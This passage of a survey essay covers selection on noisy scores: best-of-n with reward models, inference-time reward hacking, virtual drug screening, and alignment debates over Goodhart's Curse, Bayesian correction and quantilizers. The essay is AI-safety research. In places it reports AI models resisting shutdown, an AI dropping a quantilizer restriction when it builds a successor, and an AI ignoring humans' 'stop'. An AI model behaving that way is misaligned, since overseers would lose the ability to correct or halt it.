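Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had already shown in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that reinforcement learning can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, even if developers penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior.

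The return to average depends on how high true values can go. If a few options are far better than the rest, an extreme score may come from an extreme true value instead of an extreme error. An investor looking for the rare company that grows a thousandfold therefore has more reason to keep searching than a developer looking for a correct answer, because no answer can be better than correct.

### When the worst options are the noisiest

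Even normally distributed errors can make a search harmful if their spread depends on the option's true value. In the earlier example where wrong answers had more variable scores than right ones, the best-scoring of 10,000 answers was correct only 27% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick. A score of 6 requires an error of 4.5 standard deviations for a right answer but only 4 for a wrong one.

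Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the errors are normally distributed and largest for options with one particular true value, the chosen option's true value approaches that value as n grows, whether that value is good or bad.

They simulated the problem with true values spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 and errors about seven times as large for the worst options as for the best. They tried six levels of overall accuracy and up to 512 candidates. At four of the six levels, the true value of the chosen option peaked at between 4 and 32 candidates and then fell. With the least accurate scores, it fell by 1.94, which must have taken it below 0, the average for a random choice, since no option was worth more than 1.73. At another of these four levels, the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on typical options doesn't prevent this decline. When the best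 options had the largest errors instead, the choice was still improving at 512 candidates at all six levels.

A score is likely to behave like this when careful work on an option reduces both its faults and the uncertainty about it. For example, a vague project proposal may be both worse than a detailed one and harder to evaluate.

### Evidence from simulated and real scores

Gui and colleagues also ran 162 simulated settings, combining three distributions of true values, nine kinds of error and six levels of accuracy. They simulated 20,000 searches in each setting, again with up to 512 candidates. When true values were evenly spread and errors were normal or Laplace, the choice never got worse as the number of candidates grew, apart from small fluctuations that chance could explain. With the four heaviest-tailed kinds of error, it got worse at every level of accuracy.

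More accurate scores delayed the fall and made it smaller, but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best n only from 12 to 32. The drop between the best n and n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30.

The simulations mainly confirm the mathematics and don't show whether real reward models have such errors. Gui and colleagues examined that question using published data on 13 reward models. Each reward model had scored answers to five sets of questions, giving 65 pairings of reward model and task. Four language models had written 32 answers per question, and the correctness of every answer was known.

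In 59 of the 65 pairings, the four top-scoring answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. In four of those, the best n was 1, so a developer would have done better to ignore the scores. The wrong programs with high scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to contain documentation, though this does not prove that the reward models were responding to those features.

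An ordinary check of pairwise accuracy is enough to find these failures. In the six failing pairings, the reward model ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly, which is about chance or worse. The data therefore contain no clear case of a reward model that is good in general but fails on its highest-scoring answers. With only 32 answers per question, they could hardly have shown a failure that appears only at large n.

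A second test went up to 256 answers, using two sets of math problems and four reward models. Accuracy never fell by a statistically significant amount when the reward models were given both the question and the answer, as usual. It fell clearly only when one reward model was given the answers to the harder problems without the questions. In that case, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder, in the usual chat format, did not cause a significant fall, so the missing question alone cannot explain the drop.

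### Using known answers to set a limit

Gui and colleagues tested an audit on the 65 pairings, using a sample of answers whose correctness is known. They split the questions in half and checked on the first half whether the four top-scoring answers were correct less often than average. If so, they limited n to the value that had worked best on that half. Otherwise, they kept n = 32. They measured the effect on the second half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test.

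Compared with always using n = 32, the audit raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 pairings, and by 9.2 points over the six with bad top scores. It was very good at identifying where a limit would help. The share of correctly ranked pairs was about as good at this, but only the audit also shows which values of n are at risk.

A limit set for one language model may be wrong for another. On MBPP+, one reward model's top-scoring answers were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but about 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. A developer who changes the language model therefore needs to repeat the audit, even if the reward model stays the same.

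### One turning point or several

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that would make the best n easy to find. According to the theorem, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward of the best of n candidates has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

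The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the average true value at score quantile u is

Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰,

which always lies between 0 and 1. By the identity above, the best of n is then worth n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100) on average.

| n | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.55 |
| 26 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 |

This curve has two turning points, a peak at n = 4 and a low point at n = 26. The proof by Khalaf and colleagues relies on a theorem about averages of a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with n. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result that does hold, that V(n) has no more turning points than Q. If true value rises with the score up to some quantile and then falls, V(n) has only one peak, and the best rule is to stop at the first n where another candidate doesn't help. They add that Q can have several peaks when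 easy and hard questions are mixed.

HedgeTune, the procedure that Khalaf and colleagues built on their theorem, is still useful when there is a single peak. The developer first collects answers that have both a reward model's score and a true score, and converts the reward model's scores to quantiles. HedgeTune then finds the n at which the slope of V(n) is zero:

∫ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

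If V(n) has more than one turning point, a solution to the equation may be a low point. In the example above, the equation has solutions near 4 and 26. Plotting V(n) for every n up to the number of answers collected avoids mistaking a low point for a high one.

HedgeTune can also tune a softened selection rule, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 each answer is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-n. The rule resembles the randomized picking described earlier, but its purpose here is to avoid relying too heavily on the highest scores.

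Khalaf and colleagues tested the tuned rule on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the score perfect for the lower 95% of answers and reversed the order of the top 5%. From about n = 50 onward, the tuned rule's average true reward was about 10% higher than best-of-n's. They also trained reward models on preference labels from a larger gold model, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels. Where best-of-n eventually got worse, the tuned rule kept the peak reward at larger n. Where the score and the gold model disagreed from the start, the best setting was λ = 0.

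In the data that Gui and colleagues used, a softened rule based on score ranks gained 0.68 points over all pairings and 9.2 over the six bad ones, about as much as their limit on n. Both methods need some true labels. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use, but that model's errors then affect the tuning.

### Screening billions of molecules

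Drug researchers search far larger sets of options than anyone has tested with best-of-n. In virtual screening, a docking program fits each molecule in a library into the binding site of a protein and scores the fit. Chemists then make some of the top-ranking molecules and test whether they bind. Libraries have grown from millions of molecules to billions, so there is some evidence on whether searching a larger one gives better results.

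So far, screening more molecules has mostly produced better hits. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares two screens for molecules that block β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from some antibiotics. One screen docked 99 million molecules and tested 44 of them, while the other docked 1.7 billion and tested 1,521. The hit rate, the share of tested molecules that worked, was twice as high in the larger screen, and the hits were more potent. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports a similar result for 2.6 billion molecules against 7 million.

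The size of the improvement is uncertain because the smaller screens tested so few molecules. Five of the 44 worked, which is compatible with a true hit rate from about 5% to 24%. The smaller cannabinoid screen tested only 34. medchemash writes in *virtual screening validated* that simulations in the β-lactamase study suggest a reliable hit rate requires testing at least 100 molecules.

Searching more candidates also makes errors at the top of the list more common. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) found that the best scores keep improving as libraries grow, but that the number of molecules with falsely high scores also rises. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) warns that these artifacts can dominate the list of hits. Practical Fragments (2024) describes them as molecules that score well on the computer but are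 completely inactive in the laboratory.

Even rare errors can dominate the top scores if the library is large enough. Suppose one molecule in a million is an artifact that outscores every genuine binder. A library of 10 million contains about 10 of them, which would hardly affect a list of 1,000 candidates for testing. A library of a billion contains about 1,000, enough to fill the list. Real artifacts are mixed in with genuine binders, so the hit rate would fall more gradually. The higher hit rate in the β-lactamase screen suggests that artifacts did not dominate the top scores at 1.7 billion molecules, but this may differ between proteins.

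Chemists also have an advantage over someone who uses only the top-scoring option, such as a developer who shows users only the highest-scoring answer. Chemists usually test dozens of candidates and keep the ones that work, so an artifact wastes one test. The developer has no later test to catch an artifact before users see it.

One remedy is to rescore the top of the list with a different kind of method, because an error peculiar to one scoring function is unlikely to recur in another. In the 2024 study of artifacts, rescoring lowered the rank of inactive molecules for nine proteins and had relatively little effect on true binders. The test was retrospective, on molecules whose activity was already known. Newer methods are not necessarily better. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that AI models had difficulty separating true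 binders from false positives on existing hit lists. These models predict the structure of a protein together with a bound molecule.

### A stopping procedure

Someone who has to set n can combine these results as follows:

1. Take a sample of decisions like the ones to come. For each, collect K candidates, where K is at least as large as any n under consideration.
2. Score all the candidates and measure their true values, or have experts judge them.
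3. Sort each set by score and average the true values at each rank. If the average falls near the top, large searches are risky.
4. Calculate V(n) for every n up to K, using the formula for subsets in the previous section.
5. Choose the n where V(n) minus the cost of searching is highest.
6. Check that n on decisions not used in the earlier steps, since the best of several measured values of n is itself a noisy winner.

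Gui and colleagues suggest a further check on the errors, which is to plot the share of known bad options that score above each level, on a logarithmic scale. A curve that gets steadily steeper suggests tails like those of normal errors, a straight line suggests Laplace errors, and a curve that flattens out suggests heavy tails. The check needs many bad options because it depends on the shape of the curve at the highest scores.

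A curve that rises up to K does not show that V(n) will keep rising past K, however large K is. Gui and colleagues prove that there is always some scoring flaw rare enough to leave the measured curve almost unchanged that still makes the chosen candidate only average at a larger n. A flaw half as common stays hidden over about twice the range of n.

In some of their simulations, for example, the errors came from a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal. With evenly spread true values, the choice was still improving at 512 candidates at every level of accuracy, although in theory it must eventually fall back to average. Anyone who saw only those results and then searched a million candidates would be relying on an untested assumption about the largest errors. It is safer to keep K as the limit until someone has measured true values in a larger search.

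## Whether the effect is only disappointment or a route to catastrophe

Some researchers regard selection on noisy scores as a mild source of disappointment, while others see it as a reason to expect disaster from powerful AI. A flaw too rare to find by testing is a remote worry for a company choosing projects, but it is a central worry in AI alignment because an AI system might search far more plans than anyone could check and then act on the one with the highest score.

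### The case for harmlessness

Garrabrant called regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of his four mechanisms. If it is the only problem, he advises still choosing the option with the highest score. In the earlier model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among a million options has an average score of 6.9 and an average true value of 3.4, while the true value of a random option averages zero.

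*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law at all, because the law is about measures that stop working once they become targets. It argues for keeping the name for failures that go beyond the ordinary error of an imperfect measure. When a coach picks basketball players by height, for example, the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. But if average ability rises with height across the whole range, height is still a decent measure among the very tall.

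Manheim and Garrabrant admit in a footnote that their categories don't match what was originally discussed. They also define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. With normal noise, it is debatable whether anything collapses. When true values and errors vary equally, the expected true value is half the score at every score, so the line that predicts true value from score never changes. But the correlation falls from 0.71 among all options to 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because the scores in that group are similar. Someone who sees only the selected options could conclude that the measure has stopped working. The critic mentions this fall in correlation but doubts that it is what Garrabrant meant.

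Calling noisy selection a form of Goodhart's law may lead people to assume that it is as dangerous as the other forms, or that a remedy for noise also works against those forms.

### "Just use Bayes"

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, says that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" This is the shrinkage described earlier, and the paper's example shows that it can improve the choice as well as the forecast. True values have a variance of 1, and every score is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal chance. A score of 11.5 then almost certainly belongs to an option worth 1.5, and a score of −7.5 to one worth 2.5. Someone who ranks 100 options by raw score picks the best of the 50 or so whose scores are too high. That option scores about 12.2 on average but is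 worth only about 2.2. Someone who uses Bayes' rule picks the best of all 100, which is worth about 2.5 on average, and expects no more than that.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this may not be enough. The calculation is very often too hard to carry out, and its result can be trusted only if one of the possibilities in the prior is true, an assumption called realizability. They doubt that a prior could anticipate the problems with proposals that a search has optimized to look good under that prior.

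In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) withdrew the claim that Bayes' rule fully deals with even regressional Goodhart. The corrected estimates are right on average according to the chooser's own prior. But an outsider may see that they are consistently too high, and if the prior leaves out the truth, Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that the chooser will ever correct this. Demski would instead require calibration, meaning that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering those of a given size. A chooser can learn calibration from experience, but only for sizes of estimate that come up often, and the option that wins an unusually large search will have an estimate of a size the chooser has rarely or never seen.

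### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, coined "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. The view that the effect is only disappointment grew partly out of his view that it could lead to catastrophe. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a forerunner of Garrabrant's taxonomy, started from Yudkowsky's term and listed regression to the mean as the first level.

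The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* sets out Yudkowsky's argument, which can be divided into six steps. Only one of them follows from selection on noise.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| People try to give an AI their values, and it ends up with a measure that is right on average but wrong in places | Assumption about how people will build AI |
| The AI searches a vast number of plans for one that scores very high | Assumption about powerful AI |
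| The winning plan is probably worth less than its score | Selection on noise |
| The errors are much larger for some plans than for others, so a wide search ends up among those plans | Added assumption about the errors |
| Those plans are very bad by human standards | Added assumption about value |
| Nobody notices and corrects the problem in time | Added assumption about control |

The step about value assumes that value is fragile, meaning that a world missing one important thing may be worth almost nothing. Arbital gives the example of an AI trained to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness. Such an AI might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, which would score extremely well but contain no happiness.

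Arbital illustrates the step about errors with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimation errors of $2, and five are worth −$20 each, with errors of $100. By direct calculation, someone who takes the highest estimate picks a bad action about 90% of the time and loses $17 on average. However, half of the actions are bad, so even a random pick would lose $5 on average. It is harder to tell whether a search can go badly wrong when nearly all of the options are fine.

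Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had yet stated the exact conditions for the curse "in a convincing way". Arbital credits Garrabrant with a counterexample, the harmless case in which true values and errors are both normally distributed. It also notes that, in the smile example, maximizing true happiness would produce more smiles than usual, but maximizing smiles would produce no happiness. The later results on heavy-tailed errors and unequal noise, described in the previous section, supply some of the missing conditions.

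### One harmful plan in 10,000

Suppose the true values and errors of ordinary plans each have a standard deviation of 1, as before, and doing nothing is worth zero. One plan in 10,000 is harmful, with a true value of −10 and a score error with a standard deviation of 8. The scores are unbiased, so harmful plans score −10 on average. But about one in 60 of them scores above 7, compared with fewer than one in two million ordinary plans.

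| Plans searched | Chance that the winner is harmful | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.7% | 2.39 |
| 100,000 | 19% | 0.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | −7.6 |

Searching a few thousand plans works well, but searching a million usually ends in harm, even though harmful plans are equally rare in both cases. With a million plans, the winner's score averages about 10, so the measure of value doesn't reveal the harm.

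Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones cause the harm. All the figures below are for a million plans.

| Change | Chance that the winner is harmful | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | −7.6 |
| All errors have a standard deviation of 1 | almost 0% | 3.4 |
| All errors have a standard deviation of 8 | almost 0% | 0.6 |
| The rare plans are worth 0 instead of −10 | none are harmful | about 0 |
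| There are no rare plans | none are harmful | 3.4 |
| The chooser has a correct prior | 1.4% | 2.8 |
| The chooser thinks harmful plans are 100 times rarer than they are | about 30% | −0.6 |

Harm requires plans that are both bad and unusually hard to score. If every plan's error has a standard deviation of 8, the choice loses most of its value, but harmful plans have no advantage and almost never win. If errors are unequal but the rare, noisy plans are worth zero, one of those plans nearly always wins, so the search gains nothing and does no damage.

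A chooser with a correct prior knows how common harmful plans are and how noisy their scores are, but not which plans are harmful. A higher score raises a plan's expected value only up to about 5.9. Above that, the growing chance that the plan is harmful outweighs the higher value it would have if it were ordinary. A plan that scores 8 has a 93% chance of being harmful. The chooser therefore takes a plan that scores about 5.9, even when others score higher. A more cautious chooser could take one that scores 5, which lowers the chance of harm to 0.16% and the expected value to 2.5.

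The last row of the table shows how much depends on that prior. A chooser who underestimates the number of harmful plans by a factor of 100 expects the selected plan to be worth 3.4 on average, but has a 30% chance of picking a harmful one. Checking 1,000 random plans would probably not correct the mistake, because nine in ten such samples contain no harmful plan.

In this example, about 50 of the million plans would score below −10, which ordinary plans practically never do, so the chooser could tell that some scores are much noisier than others. The chooser would not get this warning if the errors for harmful plans were large only in the upward direction, which might happen if those plans exploit a loophole in the measure.

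### An agent that knows its measure may be wrong

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has argued in several posts that an AI can avoid most of the problem if it properly accounts for its uncertainty about human values. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he considers an agent that knows almost nothing about how its proxy is wrong. If the proxy is equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors cancel and the agent maximizes the proxy. But people who worry about Goodhart's law also believe that maximizing the proxy would go badly, and Armstrong shows that adding this belief alone changes what the agent chooses.

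Suppose doing nothing is worth zero, a moderate plan scores 6 and is worth 6, and an extreme plan scores 10 but is worth either 22 or −2, with equal chance. The extreme plan is worth 10 on average, so the agent picks it. If the agent learns that the extreme plan is worse than doing nothing, it can rule out 22 and will choose the moderate plan.

A commenter under the post objects that this fact provides little information about other plans. If a very different extreme plan scores 9.9 and its error is unrelated to the first plan's, the agent will choose that one instead. Armstrong accepts that one such fact isn't enough to find the right values and proposes adding more of what people know.

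Another commenter gives an example in which the agent can't tell when to stop. Utility is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x and y can't add up to more than 20. The agent starts with x = 2 and y = 10, which gives a utility of 22. Raising x to 10 increases utility to 30. Beyond that, x can grow only if y shrinks, and at x = 20 utility has fallen to 20, less than at the start. An agent that knew only that proxies eventually fail could not work out that the turning point is at 10, because that depends on the limit and on how much y matters.

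An agent can also consider several possible measures of value and maximize their average, weighted by how likely each is to be right. Demski doubts that this is safe, because an average of several slightly wrong measures is also slightly wrong. He also points out that the true measure might need a weight of more than one half to be sure of any influence. Suppose an agent must divide one unit of resources between two goals, and the true goal has a weight of 40%. If each goal's value is proportional to the resources it gets, the agent gives everything to the other goal.

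Armstrong replied that this happens only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, the same agent devotes 31% of them to the true goal and achieves 55% of its possible value. Armstrong thinks that human values are more like this, with steep losses when something important runs out, and that the agent needs to know it. A well-informed agent would then have a strong reason to compromise, because of the same fragility that makes Yudkowsky's argument alarming. Demski agreed that such information helps, and they left open whether it could solve the problem completely.

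Arbital raises a different problem. An AI's uncertainty may protect people only for a while. Suppose programmers define human values in terms of the human brain, but get the definition slightly wrong. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats a shout of "stop!" as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that feeding people heroin best satisfies the definition. The AI is now certain, so it no longer treats the shouting as evidence. The error was there from the beginning, but it stayed hidden while the AI knew little about brains. Arbital adds that an AI cautious enough to avoid every such error might never act at all, which would tempt its programmers to switch off some of the caution.

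The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research program AI Safety Camp, accepts that an agent with ideal beliefs about value would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed. But the right prior is also hard to get because the best actions usually lie far from the situations in which designers have data about true value. The agent must therefore rely most on its prior for the actions the designers know least about.

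### Limiting the search instead of correcting the score

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a method that doesn't require a prior over errors. A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, starts from a collection of plans that people trust on average, such as those a careful person might propose. It keeps the top fraction f by score and picks one of those plans at random. If scores in the trusted collection are too high by c on average, the chosen plan's score is too high by at most c/f on average, even if all the overestimation is among the top plans.

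In the example with harmful plans, picking at random from the top 1% gives an average true value of 1.9 and a 0.05% chance of harm. These figures are the same whether there are 10,000 plans or a billion. Picking from the top 0.1% raises the average to 2.3 and the chance of harm to 0.4%. The results for the top 1% are close to those for taking the best of 100 plans, since neither method can make choosing a harmful plan more than 100 times as likely as it would be with a random pick from all the plans.

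The protection depends on how common harmful plans are in the trusted collection. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a collection would come from and how to set f, since lowering it seems to improve results up to the point of failure, which may come suddenly. They also point out that a quantilizing AI has no particular reason to keep this restriction when it improves itself or builds a successor.

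### Losing gains or ending up worse off

Proxies can also do harm without any noise. In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth distinguishes two kinds of loss in a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In the model, true value depends on several features of the world, but the proxy measures only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one feature eventually means giving up some of another. As the proxy approaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out falls to its lowest possible level.

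In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y, true value is x + y, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20. True value is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both 3.32. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0.

| Starting point | Value at the start | Value after maximizing the proxy | Loss compared with the best state | Loss compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
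| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

The loss compared with the best state corresponds to regret in the earlier sections. It occurs whenever the best state keeps at least one unmeasured feature above its minimum, which Neth considers likely. For the result to be worse than the starting state, the world must already contain so much of some unmeasured feature that no improvement elsewhere could make up for its disappearance. Neth finds this plausible too, but it is an assumption about the present world and doesn't follow from using a proxy.

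Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that overoptimization is guaranteed under a mathematical condition. Neth replies that their theorem shows harm only if unmeasured features can fall far enough, as the second row of the table illustrates. The condition also excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit, though proxies can fail there too.

All these results describe what happens eventually, without showing how soon. Neth therefore thinks it is a plausible remedy to maximize the proxy until things get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This works only if people can tell that things are getting worse and can still stop the process. In public policy, laws or institutions may make it hard to stop. An AI system might resist being switched off, and Neth cites some evidence of this in current language models, though it is unclear how much of it is role-play.

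*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) reaches a similarly conditional result about training language models on human feedback. In its economic model, this training makes people better off when the objective is stable and matches what they want, but it can amplify the error when the learned reward departs from true quality. If objectives may change, Gans generally favors training a system to predict accurately and applying preferences afterwards, when people can adjust them more easily.

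### What experiments can show about stronger optimizers

The experiments with reward models support one of Yudkowsky's added assumptions, that errors are larger for some kinds of options than for others. But the worst outcome in those experiments was a wrong or useless answer, so they can't show whether any disastrous plans would score well, or whether people would catch them in time.

They also cover much smaller searches than those Yudkowsky has in mind, with at most tens of thousands of answers per question. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down while optimization is weak. They expect regressional failure to appear first and adversarial failure last, so success against noise is weak evidence of safety under stronger optimization.

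The example with harmful plans shows how misleading a small test can be. Suppose a researcher runs 100 searches of 1,000 plans each and measures the true value of every winner. There is a 71% chance that none of the winners is harmful, and the winners' average true value would rise steadily with search size up to 1,000 plans. Extrapolating that trend to a million plans would predict an average of 3.4, when the actual average is −7.6.

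Counting candidates may also understate how hard an AI system searches. Best-of-n draws answers at random, whereas training follows the direction in which the score rises, and Arbital argues that this too selects for errors. A commenter there compares the problem to adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to fool a neural network. People usually find these by following the score upward, which works because images and other complex inputs can vary in so many ways. Garrabrant's counterexample has only two variables, so a search has far fewer ways to change the input.

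A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objects that "Goodhart's curse applies" is not enough to conclude that a particular safety proposal will fail. The commenter has in mind proposals in which a person observes AI systems and favors those that seem to do what the person wants. These proposals are still subject to selection effects, because human judgment is also a noisy score. Whether the result is disappointment or disaster depends on how common harmful plans are, how much harder they are to judge than ordinary ones, and how widely the system searches. The example above assumed values for all three, and nobody has measured them for a powerful AI system.
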